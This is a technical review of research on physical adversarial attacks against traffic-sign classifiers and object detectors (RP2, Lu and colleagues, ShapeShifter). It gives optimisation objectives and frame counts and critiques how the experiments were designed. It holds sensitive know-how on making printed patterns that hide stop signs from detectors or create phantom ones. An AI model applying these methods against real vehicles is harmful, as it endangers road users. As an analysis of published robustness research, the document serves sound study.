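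The table supports this less well than the paper's title suggests. YOLO missed 72% of the clean signs from 1.5 metres, so an attack had few detections left to prevent. The fast patterns computed against the classifier also became stronger with distance. From 1.5 metres YOLO detected about 2 of 30 signs with these patterns (7%), compared with 9 of 30 clean ones. The team thought the camera could still pick up these patterns from further away because they were coarser, which would mean that distance weakens fine patterns in particular.

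The team also attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen, running YOLO on two frames per second. YOLO labelled one altered sign a sports ball in two frames. Otherwise it treated altered and clean prints alike, though the paper gives no frame counts. The attack was also crude because it pushed every number in YOLO's output towards zero, including box coordinates that have nothing to do with hiding a sign. The team acknowledged that this may have weakened their patterns.

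Within days, Athalye (2017) replied in *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post for OpenAI. He agreed that ordinary adversarial images are fragile. A classifier labelled his picture of a cat "desktop computer" until he enlarged it by a factor of 1.002, which adds about half a pixel to a picture 300 pixels wide. But when he computed the adversarial pattern over many random zooms, the wrong label survived at every scale he wanted. This was the idea behind Expectation over Transformation. It answered the general argument that a moving camera protects a network, but it left the question open for detectors because Athalye had attacked a classifier.

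### October: the RP2 signs in front of two detectors

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two off-the-shelf detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos that the RP2 team had published. Both were trained on MS-COCO or similar general image datasets, without any training to resist attacks. The detectors found the stop sign in every sample photograph from the RP2 paper.

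In the drive-by videos, both detectors detected the poster and sticker signs about as well as real ones, and Faster R-CNN was more accurate than YOLO. Both had trouble with small, distant signs, especially YOLO. The RP2 team then supplied full-resolution versions of the videos, in which YOLO did better and Faster R-CNN detected even distant signs.

The paper reports no detection rates for these tests. Lu and colleagues compared the results by eye and wrote that the effects were so strong that there was "no point in significance testing". Judging by eye is reasonable for the main finding, since a sign detected in nearly every frame is plainly not hidden, but it would not reveal a smaller effect, such as a detector finding the altered sign a second later than a clean one.

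The RP2 team had optimised these patterns only for their two classifiers, so the October test was a transfer attack on networks with different structures and training data. MS-COCO has a label for stop signs but none for speed limits, so a detector trained on it could not have output the label the patterns were meant to produce. The signs might have failed for these reasons alone, even if detectors were easy to attack.

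Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet produced a printed sign that fooled a detector. They wrote, "We do not claim that detectors are necessarily immune to physical adversarial examples."

### Why a classifier result may not carry over

In their October paper, Lu and colleagues give four reasons why a classifier that is given cropped pictures is a poor substitute for a detector. They did not test these reasons separately, but other results from the two groups are relevant to each.

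Cropping a sign tightly and resizing the crop to 32 by 32 pixels removes much of the variation in scale and slant. A sign 40 feet away fills as much of the picture as one 5 feet away and is only blurrier, while a sign seen from the side is stretched back towards its full width. Lu and colleagues therefore doubted that RP2 had shown any robustness to distance and angle. Their doubt goes a little too far, because the success of RP2's stickers still varied with both. Lu and colleagues also conceded that a detector's own boxes may remove much of the same variation when the object is flat, in which case cropping would not make the classifier much easier to attack.

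**The classifiers worked on very small pictures.** Lu and colleagues argued that an attacker has to change fewer pixels to confuse a classifier with a 32 by 32 input, whereas each YOLO prediction draws on at least 64 by 64 pixels. This is the weakest of their reasons. The figure of 64 comes from a 7 by 7 grid on a 448-pixel picture, but the version of YOLO v2 that Eykholt and colleagues later attacked has a 19 by 19 grid, with cells only 32 pixels wide. Cell size also doesn't determine how many pixels the sign covers, and a distant stop sign may be only 30 pixels wide in the full scene. Sticker attacks have since worked on Inception v3, a classifier that takes much larger pictures. In the final version of the RP2 paper, Evtimov and colleagues put stickers on a microwave and a coffee mug, and Inception v3 labelled the microwave a phone in 9 of 10 views and the mug a cash machine in 10 of 14.

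**Detector boxes shift around the object.** Researchers usually count a detection as correct if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes is at least half the total area they cover. A predicted box of the right size can therefore be off to one side by a third of the sign's width and still count, because the two boxes share two-thirds of a box's area and together cover four-thirds. In LISA-CNN's 32-pixel input, a crop that far off would move a sticker by more than 10 pixels, so a pattern that works only in one position within the crop would fail.

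This is the most important of the four reasons, and the RP2 team accepted a version of it. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues wrote in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017) that patterns not optimised for changes of position would probably fail when the object moved within the scene. But in their later cropping test, both classifiers still mislabelled the stop sign at least 90% of the time, which suggests that shifts weaken the attack less than Lu and colleagues expected.

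Detectors such as YOLO also use pixels outside a box when they decide where the box goes and what is in it, so a pattern on the sign affects only part of what they rely on. The July data fit this. YOLO detected 30% of the clean signs in the full photographs but only 11% after the team cropped out the background. It detected 65% when the team printed the same crops and photographed the pages from 0.5 metres, which put a background around the signs again. However, cropping also makes the sign fill the whole picture, which is unusual for a detector, so the sign's size may explain as much of the drop as the missing background does.

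Lu and colleagues also argued on theoretical grounds that images that fool a classifier must be rare among natural pictures, because the classifier is so accurate on ordinary tests. A pattern that works across two viewing angles and a range of distances needs a continuous family of such images, and they saw no reason why a network's errors should follow the movement of a camera. They thought it more likely that tight cropping had removed the movement. But an attack that averages over many views searches for such a family, and two months later they found one in their own experiment.

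### December: a pattern computed against Faster R-CNN

Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, made a white-box attack on Faster R-CNN. They filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and took five frames from each. They used 12 of the videos to compute the pattern, 5 to decide when to stop, and 5 for testing. In every frame they marked the eight corners of the sign by hand, so that software could place the pattern on it at the right size, angle and brightness. The program then searched for the pattern $\mathcal{T}$ with the lowest value of

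$$\Phi(\mathcal{T}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \operatorname*{mean}_{b \in B_s(\mathcal{I}(\mathcal{M}_i, \mathcal{T}))} \phi_s(b)$$

Here $N$ is the number of frames, $\mathcal{M}_i$ is the placement of the sign in frame $i$, and $\mathcal{I}(\mathcal{M}_i, \mathcal{T})$ is that frame with the pattern on the sign. $B_s$ is the set of boxes in which Faster R-CNN finds a stop sign, and $\phi_s(b)$ is the stop-sign score for box $b$. The detector produces these boxes, and they fit the sign differently in each frame, so the optimiser has to find a pattern that still works when the box shifts. RP2 used hand-made crops, which did not require this.

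A tiny change was enough to hide the sign in a single photograph, but a pattern that worked across many frames had to change the sign heavily. The team tried adding a penalty for distance from a normal stop sign, as RP2 does, but this altered the look of the pattern without making it faint. They made three patterns, the first without the penalty and the other two with it. The optimiser stopped working on patterns 1 and 2 once they fooled the detector in 90% of the validation frames. It ran for a large fixed number of steps on pattern 3, and the paper describes the resulting change as extremely large.

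The team first used software to place the patterns on signs in the video frames. They then printed the patterns, stuck them to a real 30-inch stop sign, and drove past it. Most of the runs also included a clean 20-inch stop sign for comparison.

| Pattern | Altered sign detected in digital frames | Printed sign detected on the road | Clean sign detected on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 110 | 121 of 185 (65%) | 109 of 187 (58%) |
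| 2 | 10 of 110 | 86 of 201 (43%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| 3 | 1 of 40 | 78 of 209 (37%) | 151 of 205 (74%) |

All three patterns nearly always hid the sign in the digital frames, but in print only pattern 3 made a clear difference. The table may understate the patterns' effect, because the difference in size made the clean sign harder to detect from far away. Even so, the printed patterns did little on the road unless they were extreme.

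Detection of the altered sign depended heavily on the background. With a bright print of pattern 3 in front of trees, Faster R-CNN detected the altered sign in 1 of 35 frames and the clean sign in 29 of 35. Against the sky, it detected the same print in 22 of 24 frames at close range. Farther away in that run, it also missed nearly all the clean signs, so its misses of the altered sign at that distance are not evidence that the attack worked.

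In *ShapeShifter*, a paper on a rival attack, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) objected that the change was very large and that the sign contrasted so poorly with its background that even a person would struggle to see it. Lu and colleagues had themselves raised the possibility of poor contrast in the caption to their pictures of the successful run. The clean sign shows that distance and light were good enough to detect a normal red sign, but ruling out poor contrast would require testing an equally dull sign without a computed pattern, which Lu's team did not make. Their best physical result is therefore hard to interpret, because some of the effect may be plain camouflage.

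The patterns transferred only weakly to YOLO. The paper reports that the digital versions succeeded about half the time. That matches the frames with trees behind the sign, where YOLO detected 47 of 104 altered signs, but with sky behind the sign it detected 138 of 156. YOLO detected printed pattern 3 in about half of the road frames, but the paper gives no YOLO counts for the clean sign, so it is unknown how many of the misses the pattern caused.

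Lu and colleagues took the need for such large changes as evidence that box prediction acts as a natural defence. Their single-photograph result makes this doubtful, because Faster R-CNN predicts boxes there too and a tiny change defeated it. The attack became difficult when one pattern had to work across many views, and the experiment does not separate the effect of shifting boxes from the effects of distance, angle and light.

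Large patterns did help the attacker in one way, by withstanding blurring better than faint ones. When the team blurred each picture by halving its resolution and enlarging it again, Faster R-CNN recovered all 10 signs with faint single-photograph patterns, but only 8 of 110 with the large pattern 1. The team suspected that faint patterns rely on many tiny numerical effects adding up, which blurring destroys, and that the network responds to a large pattern much as it does to the shape of a real object.

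Such a pattern needs a large area of the sign. When Lu and colleagues confined the change to one region of the stop sign, as a sticker would, it sometimes hid distant signs in the digital frames but failed at medium and close range. That same month, however, the RP2 team reported that their stickers hid a stop sign from YOLO until the camera came close.

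## RP2 rebuilt to hide stop signs from YOLO v2, 2018

The RP2 team announced its first result on detectors in December 2017, in a short note and a blog post that did not describe the algorithm. Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017) wrote in the post, *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, that YOLO v2 detected a real stop sign with their stickers on it only from about 3 to 4 feet away, and that a self-driving car would not see such a sign. Eykholt and colleagues presented the method and measurements in August 2018, in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, at a USENIX security workshop in Baltimore.

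The 2018 attack on YOLO v2 kept RP2's mask, its penalty for unprintable colours and its average over many views. It changed the loss, the way the program varies the view, and the penalty on the pattern itself.

### Lowering the highest score in the scene

RP2's original loss compared a classifier's single list of probabilities with the label the attacker wanted. YOLO v2 produces 1,805 boxes, each with its own list, so the team replaced that loss with one number taken from the whole output:

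$$J_d(x,y) = \max_{s \in S^2,\; b \in B} P\big(s, b, y, f_\theta(x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a scene containing the altered sign, and $f_\theta(x)$ is the detector's output, the block of $19 \times 19 \times 425$ numbers. The index $s$ runs over the 361 grid cells and $b$ over the 5 boxes in each cell. The function $P$ extracts one box's probability for the label $y$, in this case "stop sign", from the output. The loss is therefore the highest stop-sign probability of any box, and the program changes the pattern to push that probability below the detection threshold.

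Averaging over the boxes could hide one that still detects the sign. Suppose ten boxes cover the sign, nine with a stop-sign probability of 0.02 and one with 0.8. The average is 0.098, just under a threshold of 0.1, but the detector may still report the sign because of the one strong box. The maximum is 0.8, so the program keeps lowering that box's probability until another box has the highest value, and then works on that one.

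Using the maximum has a drawback, because each step uses only one box per picture. Researchers still use both the maximum and the average. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), which also attacks YOLO v2, lowers the highest objectness score, while *CDUPatch* (2025), an attack on detectors that combine visible and infrared pictures, lowers the average detection score.

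The 2018 paper defines $P$ as the class probability alone, but YOLO v2 applies its threshold to the class probability multiplied by the box confidence. The confidence is never more than 1, so the product can't exceed the class probability. Pushing every stop-sign probability below the threshold is therefore enough to hide the sign, but it is more than the attacker needs. A box with a stop-sign probability of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.05 has a product of 0.045, so YOLO v2 would discard it, but the loss would still treat it as the worst box in the scene.

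With the new loss, the attacker also no longer controls what the detector reports instead of a stop sign. In the original RP2 objective, $y^*$ was the label the attacker wanted, whereas here it is the label the attacker wants to remove. Evtimov's *Physical Adversarial Examples for Image Classifiers and Object Detectors* reports that YOLO v2 labelled the sign an umbrella in one of the team's videos. Evtimov's lecture slides, *Physical Attacks on Deep Learning Systems*, identify that video as the poster attack. The published success rates count every frame without a stop-sign detection, so they can include frames in which YOLO v2 found an object but named it wrongly, which makes little difference for a car that ought to stop.

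### Moving the sign in every round

In early experiments, the patterns failed as soon as the sign moved from its original position in the picture. The program therefore places the sign at a random position and rotates it by a random angle in each round of the optimisation. This rotation is within the plane of the picture, so it does not simulate seeing the sign from one side.

Eykholt and colleagues attributed the early failures to the detector's use of the sign's surroundings, which change when the sign moves, and to the sign falling into different grid cells, which have different network weights. The second explanation fits the original YOLO better than version 2, because Redmon and Farhadi removed the layers that gave each position its own weights. YOLO v2 applies the same weights in every cell, so if a sign moves by exactly one cell, or 32 pixels, its contribution to the output also moves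 by one cell, except near the edges of the picture. If the sign moves by 10 pixels, it lies differently across the cell boundaries and the network samples it at different points. Random placement is still a reasonable remedy because it covers both these smaller shifts and the changes of background.

The team had defended the use of real photographs in its work on classifiers, but it partly retreated from that position for detectors and used computer-generated movement. It found that fitting the pattern correctly onto photographs of a rotated sign made the alignment function $T_i$ too complicated. With synthetic movement, $T_i$ only has to shift and rotate the pattern in the same way the program shifted and rotated the sign. This brought RP2 closer to Expectation over Transformation.

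It is less clear how the team handled size. The paper's introduction lists perspective, size and position among the synthetic changes, but its method section describes only position and rotation. Size matters because a sign fills more of the image as the camera approaches. At 30 feet, a camera with a 60-degree field of view captures a strip about 35 feet wide, so a 30-inch stop sign covers about 44 of the 608 pixels across YOLO v2's input. At 10 feet it covers about 132. A pattern that works at both distances has to tolerate this threefold difference in size, whether or not the method simulated it.

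### Total variation

The original RP2 objective limited the size of the pattern with a norm. In the detector experiments this gave very pixelated patterns, and the pixelation made the attack weaker, especially from far away. The team replaced the norm with total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$TV(M_x \cdot \delta) = \sum_{i,j} \Big( \big|(M_x \cdot \delta)_{i+1,j} - (M_x \cdot \delta)_{i,j}\big| + \big|(M_x \cdot \delta)_{i,j+1} - (M_x \cdot \delta)_{i,j}\big| \Big)$$

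Here $M_x \cdot \delta$ is the pattern after masking, and $i$ and $j$ are the row and column of a pixel. One part of the sum compares each pixel with the neighbour below it, and the other with the neighbour to its right.

Suppose two patterns on a patch of 4 by 4 pixels each change 8 pixels by 1 and leave the other 8 alone. In the checkerboard, changed and unchanged pixels alternate. The half-and-half block changes only the two left columns.

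| | Checkerboard | Half-and-half block |
|---|---|---|
| Changed pixels | 8 | 8 |
| L1 norm | 8 | 8 |
| L2 norm | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Total variation | 24 | 4 |
| Averaged down to 2 by 2 pixels | All four pixels are 0.5 | Left column is 1, right column is 0 |

The patch has 24 pairs of neighbours, 12 across and 12 down. In the checkerboard, every pair differs by 1, so the total variation is 24. In the block, only the four pairs along the boundary between the second and third columns differ, so the total variation is 4. Each norm has the same value for both patterns.

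The bottom row of the table shows why this matters on a road. When a sign is twice as far away, each camera pixel covers four times as much of its surface and records roughly the average colour of that area. The checkerboard turns into uniform grey, while the block keeps its full contrast. Penalising every difference between neighbouring pixels steers the optimiser towards blocks rather than checkerboards, and blocks are also easier to print.

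Unlike a norm, total variation does not keep the change small. If the program shifts all 16 pixels of the patch by 0.5, the L1 norm is 8 and the L2 norm is 2, but the total variation within the patch is zero. A large area of strong, even colour adds almost nothing to the total variation except at its edges. Eykholt and colleagues said they constrained the patterns to resemble graffiti or subtle effects of light, but the new objective has no term that favours faint patterns.

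With all three changes, the objective for hiding a sign is

$$\arg\min_{\delta} \; \lambda\, TV(M_x \cdot \delta) + \mathrm{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i \sim X^V}\, J_d\big(x_i + T_i(M_x \cdot \delta),\, y^*\big)$$

where $\lambda$ now sets the price of roughness, NPS is the same non-printability score as before, and $y^*$ is "stop sign".

The paper doesn't measure how much each change contributed. It reports that early patterns failed when the sign moved and that total variation increased the range, but gives no success rates for a version without either change. *DAP* (2023), a patch attack on person detectors, found that removing total variation from its loss made the colours in the patch change more sharply, but this result concerns the patch's appearance, not its range. Total variation has remained common, and both *CDUPatch* and *Dynamically Optimized Clusters* use it.

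### Frame counts on YOLO v2

The team tested two versions of the hiding attack. For the poster attack, the mask was an octagon covering the whole face of the sign, and the team placed the full-size print over a real stop sign. For the sticker attack, the mask was two rectangles, one at the top of the sign and one at the bottom.

They filmed each version indoors and outdoors. Each recording started 30 feet (9.1 m) from the sign and ended when the sign was completely out of view. A frame counted as a success if the detector reported no stop sign in it. The table also includes results for Faster R-CNN, which they had not used to compute the patterns.

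| Detector and setting | Poster attack | Sticker attack |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, indoors | 202 of 236 frames (86%) | 210 of 247 (85%) |
| YOLO v2, outdoors | 156 of 215 (73%) | 146 of 230 (63%) |
| Faster R-CNN, indoors | 189 of 220 (86%) | 146 of 248 (59%) |
| Faster R-CNN, outdoors | 84 of 209 (40%) | 47 of 249 (19%) |

On YOLO v2, the attack clearly improved on the signs RP2 had produced for classifiers and on Lu and colleagues' attempt to confine a pattern to one region of a sign. Indoors, two rectangular stickers now worked as well as a poster. The low detection threshold of 0.1 makes the result more impressive, because the success rates would have been the same or higher at the default of 0.25.

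Eykholt's doctoral dissertation, *Designing and Evaluating Physical Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Machine Learning Algorithms*, describes object detection as a task thought to resist attacks until this work. However, Lu and colleagues had already printed a pattern to attack Faster R-CNN.

The test was easy in several respects. Nobody drove a car, and the team left moving vehicles for later work. If the camera recorded 30 frames per second and the team counted every frame, each row of YOLO v2 figures comes from clips of 7 to 8 seconds. Covering 30 feet in that time means moving at about 4 feet per second, a walking pace. The frame totals would fit a single clip for each combination of attack and setting, so the difference between 73% and 63% outdoors may be due as much to differences between the two clips as to the kind of attack.

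The starting distance is a bigger limitation. The whole recording was made within about 45 feet of the sign, which is roughly the distance a car at 30 mph needs to stop, so the figures don't show what YOLO v2 would have detected while such a car still had room to brake.

The target was also a general-purpose detector. Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* that the stop sign is the only traffic sign this version of YOLO v2 had learned. A detector trained on dozens of sign types has to learn finer differences between signs and may respond to other features, so the result doesn't automatically carry over to it. Their survey wrongly describes the physical tests as stationary and confined to a laboratory. The camera moved, and half of the conditions were outdoors.

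### The missing clean sign

The 2018 tables include no detection rate for an ordinary stop sign filmed the same way. They count every frame without a detection as a success for the attack, including any in which the detector would also have missed a clean sign. The team's earlier formula for classifiers had corrected for errors on the clean sign.

How much this inflates the figures depends on how good the detectors are within 30 feet. YOLO v2 probably detects a clean, full-size sign in most frames at these distances. Lu and colleagues had measured low detection rates for clean printed signs, but they used small prints of photographs taken from a car, many from far away, and a real sign is much sharper. If YOLO v2 does detect most clean signs, the pattern caused most of the misses behind the indoor rates of 86% and 85%. Outdoors, a clean detection rate of 90% would lower the poster's 73% to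 70% under the formula from the classifier tests, assuming the poster also hid the sign in every frame where the detector missed the clean one. The correction grows as the attack gets weaker or the detector gets worse.

*Seeing isn't Believing* (2018), another group's paper on attacking stop-sign detectors, also defines success as the share of video frames in which the attack fools the detector.

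### Transfer to Faster R-CNN

In December 2017, Eykholt and colleagues reported that the stickers fooled Faster R-CNN in "many of the video frames". The 2018 counts were less favourable. Outdoors, the stickers hid the sign in 19% of frames and the poster hid it in 40%. The abstract gives the two rates for the poster but not the stickers, and the text calls both outdoor success rates moderate.

The missing baseline is the most serious weakness in this result. If Faster R-CNN missed a clean sign in one outdoor frame out of six or seven, ordinary misses would account for most of the stickers' 19%. The threshold also makes misses more likely. The team's version of Faster R-CNN has a default threshold of 80%, and the paper mentions no other. At that setting, a stop sign with a score of 0.75 counts as hidden, whereas with YOLO v2 the score had to be below 0.1. Lu and colleagues found Faster R-CNN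 the more accurate of the two detectors, but a high threshold can cancel that advantage.

Indoors, the poster hid the stop sign from Faster R-CNN in 86% of frames, the same share as for YOLO v2, the detector the team had computed it for. This is suspicious because attacks usually weaken when transferred to another detector. The pattern may have disrupted features that both detectors rely on, or Faster R-CNN, at a threshold of 80%, may have had trouble detecting any stop sign in that room. A few seconds of video of a clean sign there would have shown whether the room was the problem.

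The team said it ran the same videos through both detectors, but the total number of frames differs in all four cases, by 1 to 19, and the paper doesn't explain why. These differences don't affect the conclusions. Even if all 19 extra frames in the outdoor sticker test were detections, removing them would only raise the attack's success rate from 19% to 20%.

### Where the attack failed

One cause of failure was loss of detail. In poor light, from far away or at a sharp angle, the camera recorded the sign's shape, general colour and lettering but not the details of the pattern, so the detector still recognised the sign. The total variation term delays this but can't prevent it, because at a great enough distance even a large block shrinks to less than a pixel.

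Eykholt and colleagues suspected that an attack would have to change the sign's large features, such as its outline, to succeed in such conditions. Eykholt's dissertation applies the same idea to a defence that checks the label against features that people recognise and a limited attacker can't alter.

YOLO v2 detected the stop sign very often when the stickers began to leave the camera's field of view while part of the sign was still visible. The poster did not have this problem, probably because its pattern covered the whole face of the sign, so some of it was in the picture whenever the sign was. Although the baseline is missing, these detections show that YOLO v2 could recognise a stop sign that was only partly in view.

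Failures of this kind come at the end of an approach, which fits the indoor results. YOLO v2 detected the sign with stickers in 37 of the 247 indoor frames, which at a steady pace would cover about the last 4.5 feet. Outdoors, it detected the sign in 84 of 230 frames. These would cover the last 11 feet if they all came at the end, and if they were scattered, some came from farther away. Closeness alone therefore doesn't explain the drop in the attack's success rate from 85% indoors to 63% outdoors. The team attributed the better indoor results to a more stable environment, but did not test light, background and camera movement separately.

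The paper's claims about real cars are more cautious than those in the blog post. Eykholt and colleagues wrote that they had attacked only the detector, and that the effect on a complete control system was an open question. They still expected a real system to usually follow the majority of its predictions, and noted that their attack succeeded in most frames. It did so in all four combinations on YOLO v2 and in both indoor tests on Faster R-CNN. Under the same majority rule, both attacks would have failed on Faster R-CNN outdoors, the condition closest to an attack on a car whose software the attacker has never seen.

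Counting the attack as a success when it hides the sign in most frames also favors the attacker. Outdoors, YOLO v2 detected the stop sign under the poster in 59 frames, or about two seconds of video at 30 frames per second. Software that accepts a sign after a short run of detections could have found it if enough of those frames were close together.

### Making a stop sign appear

Eykholt and colleagues also introduced an appearing attack, in which a printed sticker on a wall or cupboard makes YOLO v2 report a stop sign. They suggested that such stickers could overwhelm a road-sign detector with false signs.

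The program puts the sticker at a random place in the scene during the optimisation, so that it doesn't depend on one background. It then works in two stages. It first raises a box's confidence. When the confidence passes a threshold $\tau$, set to 0.2, the program leaves it alone and raises the probability of "stop sign" instead. The paper gives the loss as

$$\text{object} = \big[P_{\text{box}}(s,b,f_\theta(x)) > \tau\big], \qquad J_c(x,y) = \text{object} + (1-\text{object}) \cdot P\big(s,b,y,f_\theta(x)\big)$$

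where $P_{\text{box}}$ is the box confidence and the square brackets, added here for clarity, equal 1 if the statement inside them is true and 0 otherwise. Read literally, this formula doesn't match the description. As soon as the confidence exceeds 0.2, $J_c$ equals 1 whatever the class probability, and the program has nothing left to raise. Below 0.2, the formula contains the class probability but not the confidence that the program is supposed to be raising. The description in words is the version that makes sense, and the printed formula is probably a slip.

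The value of 0.2 for $\tau$ suits the team's low detection threshold of 0.1. A box with a confidence just above 0.2 and a stop-sign probability just above 0.5 has a product just above 0.1, so YOLO v2 keeps it. At the default threshold of 0.25, the detector would discard the same box even if its stop-sign probability were 1, so a phantom sign would need a confidence above 0.25 to appear.

The team attached several copies of the sticker to a cupboard and an office wall and filmed them from within 10 feet. YOLO v2 falsely detected stop signs in 25% to 79% of the frames, depending on the video. The team reported no rate for a single sticker, which could be much lower because each extra copy adds another chance of a detection. If four copies were in view and each fooled the detector independently, single-sticker rates of 7% and 32% would produce false signs in 25% and 79% of frames, respectively.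 Stickers in the same frame share the same light and camera movement, so they are not independent, and this is only a rough estimate of the possible gap.

In these tests, an appearing attack was less reliable than hiding a sign, although it needs only one box above the threshold. Its success rate depended heavily on the sticker's size and surroundings and on the camera's movement. Eykholt and colleagues called the results preliminary, and thought the likely reason was that they had spent much less time on this attack and had optimised the sticker over fewer physical and digital changes.

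## ShapeShifter: posters computed directly against Faster R-CNN, 2018

Eykholt's team had tested Faster R-CNN only with patterns computed for YOLO v2. In April 2018, Chen and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Intel published ShapeShifter, a white-box attack that computes a poster directly against Faster R-CNN. Unlike Lu's pattern and RP2's hiding attack, it also lets the attacker choose which wrong label the detector gives a stop sign, such as "person".

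### Optimising through region proposals

An optimiser can follow a gradient only where small changes to the pattern cause small changes in the loss. This condition fails between the two stages of Faster R-CNN, because the pattern affects the scores that decide which region proposals survive non-maximum suppression. A small change to the pattern can therefore change which parts of the picture the second stage labels.

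Suppose two heavily overlapping boxes on a stop sign have objectness scores of 0.81 and 0.80. Non-maximum suppression keeps the box with 0.81. Lowering that score to 0.805 makes no difference, but lowering it to 0.79 means the other box is kept instead, and the second stage receives a different crop of the sign. The gradient of this choice is zero almost everywhere and undefined where the scores are equal, so it gives the optimiser no direction.

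Chen and colleagues left the choice of boxes out of the gradient. Each round of their optimisation has four steps:

1. The program places the current poster on a background picture at a random position, size and rotation.
2. It runs the first stage of Faster R-CNN, including non-maximum suppression, and records the boxes that remain.
3. It treats those boxes as fixed and computes how the second stage's labels would change if the poster changed.
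4. It adjusts the poster, discards the boxes and starts again.

The gradient in step 3 ignores how the new pattern changes the boxes, but the boxes are never more than one step out of date. Chen and colleagues found this approximation good enough in practice. They did not compare it with an attack that also targets the proposals.

ShapeShifter attacks only the labels and does not deliberately lower a box's objectness. The sign can still disappear from the output, because the detector reports nothing for a region where no label scores high enough.

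### The objective

The poster is the solution of

$$\arg\min_{x'} \; c\,\|p - x_o\|_2^2 + \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\left[\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} L_i(s, y')\right], \qquad p = \tanh(x'), \quad s = M_t(x, p)$$

- $x'$ is the set of numbers that the optimiser adjusts, and $p$ is the resulting picture of the poster.
- $x_o$ is the picture of an ordinary stop sign.
- $x$ is a background picture drawn at random from a collection, $t$ is a random transformation, and $\mathbb{E}_{x,t}$ is the average over such draws.
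- $s$ is the complete scene, which the operation $M_t$ makes by transforming the poster and pasting it onto the background.
- $m$ is the number of region proposals that remain for that scene.
- $L_i$ measures how far the label in proposal $i$ is from $y'$, the label the attacker wants.
- $c$ sets the price of departing from the ordinary stop sign.

Tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1, the scale of the pixel values here, so the optimiser can change $x'$ freely without producing an invalid colour. Chen and colleagues took this technique from Carlini and Wagner's attack on classifiers. The average over scenes is Expectation over Transformation (EOT), and the transformations used are shifts, rotations and changes of size, but not views from the side. Unlike RP2's objective, this one has no non-printability score.

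ShapeShifter's sum covers every remaining proposal and pushes each one towards the target label, whereas Lu's December attack averaged only over boxes labelled as stop signs. Read literally, the sum includes background-only proposals, but the poster can barely influence those, so the gradient comes mostly from proposals on or near the sign.

### Visibility against success

A smaller $c$ makes the pattern stronger and easier to see, because it lowers the penalty for large changes. Suppose a pattern changes 10,000 colour values by 0.2 each. The squared distance is 400, which adds 2 to the objective at $c = 0.005$ but only 0.8 at $c = 0.002$.

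Chen and colleagues found that a pattern strong enough for print needed a very small $c$, and the resulting signs were hard for people to recognise. They blamed the distance measure, because people notice colour changes more on light surfaces than on dark ones and the squared distance weights both equally. They therefore let the program change only the red part of the sign, so the white "STOP" lettering stayed readable even though the red area changed heavily. They acknowledged that a person would probably notice the alteration but expected people still to recognise a stop sign, though they did not test this on anyone.

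ShapeShifter produced posters for two target labels, "person" and "sports ball", and an untargeted poster that only had to prevent the label "stop sign". The choice of target affects how well a poster works at a distance. The detector recognised some kinds of object, such as kites, even when they were small in the picture, but it missed small trucks, so a poster aimed at "truck" would probably fail from far away.

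For each of the three goals, the researchers printed a high-confidence version with a small $c$ and a low-confidence version with a larger $c$. They chose the values of $c$ by hand to get a high success rate on digital images while keeping the sign as red as possible.

### The indoor grid

The team photographed each poster indoors from the 15 combinations of distance and angle that the RP2 team had used, at distances from 5 to 40 feet. They attacked a public version of Faster R-CNN, trained on MS-COCO, that used a network called Inception-v2 as its first layers. An attack counted as successful in a view if "stop sign" did not get the highest score. A targeted attack also aimed to make the chosen label score highest.

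| Poster | $c$ | Chosen label on top | "Stop sign" not on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, high-confidence | 0.005 | 13 of 15 (87%) | 14 of 15 (93%) |
| Person, low-confidence | 0.01 | 2 of 15 (13%) | 2 of 15 (13%) |
| Sports ball, high-confidence | 0.002 | 6 of 15 (40%) | 14 of 15 (93%) |
| Sports ball, low-confidence | 0.005 | 4 of 15 (27%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| Untargeted, high-confidence | 0.002 | n/a | 11 of 15 (73%) |
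| Untargeted, low-confidence | 0.005 | n/a | 8 of 15 (53%) |

The more visible poster did better in every pair. Printing may explain some of the gap, because the team used a photo printer for the high-confidence posters and a different printer for the others.

Chen and colleagues ignored detections with a score below 30%, rather than the software's default of 50%, and described the lower threshold as stricter on the attacker. This is true when the attack aims to hide the stop sign, because a stop sign detected with a score of 40% counts as a failure. But the lower threshold makes it easier to succeed with a chosen label, because weaker detections of that label also count. In 4 of the 13 views where "person" was the top detection, its score was between 41% and 49%, so the default threshold would reduce the success rate from 87% to 60%.

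The label also changed with distance. At 20 feet and beyond, the detector labelled the sports-ball poster "sports ball" in all five views, but at 15 feet and closer it mostly labelled it "cake". It labelled the untargeted poster "clock", with a score of 0.99, in all seven views from 10 to 20 feet, but at 25 feet it recognised the poster as a stop sign with a score of 0.91.

Faster R-CNN recognised all six posters as stop signs from 60 degrees to the side. Chen and colleagues attributed this to the lack of side views in their simulation. However, the high-confidence person and sports-ball posters still worked at 30 and 45 degrees, which the simulation had not included either.

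### Three drives through a car park

For the road test, the team used only the high-confidence posters. They set up each one beside a real stop sign in a car park and drove towards the pair from about 200 feet (61 m) away at 5 to 15 mph, filming with a phone on the windscreen. They then ran Faster R-CNN on every frame.

| Poster | Frames | Labelled "stop sign" | Given another label | Nothing detected |
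|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 1 | 190 (person) | 214 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 0 | 161 (sports ball; in one frame also apple) | 284 |
| Untargeted | 367 | 0 | 6 (bird) | 361 |

The detector recognised the real sign next to the poster in every frame of all three videos. The RP2 team's detector experiments had no such control. Distance, poor light or a weak detector can't explain the misses, because they would have affected detection of the real sign too. The drive also began far enough away to include the braking distance of a car at 30 mph. Across the three videos, Faster R-CNN recognised the altered sign in 1 of 1,217 frames, so a system that required two or three detections in a row would never have registered it.

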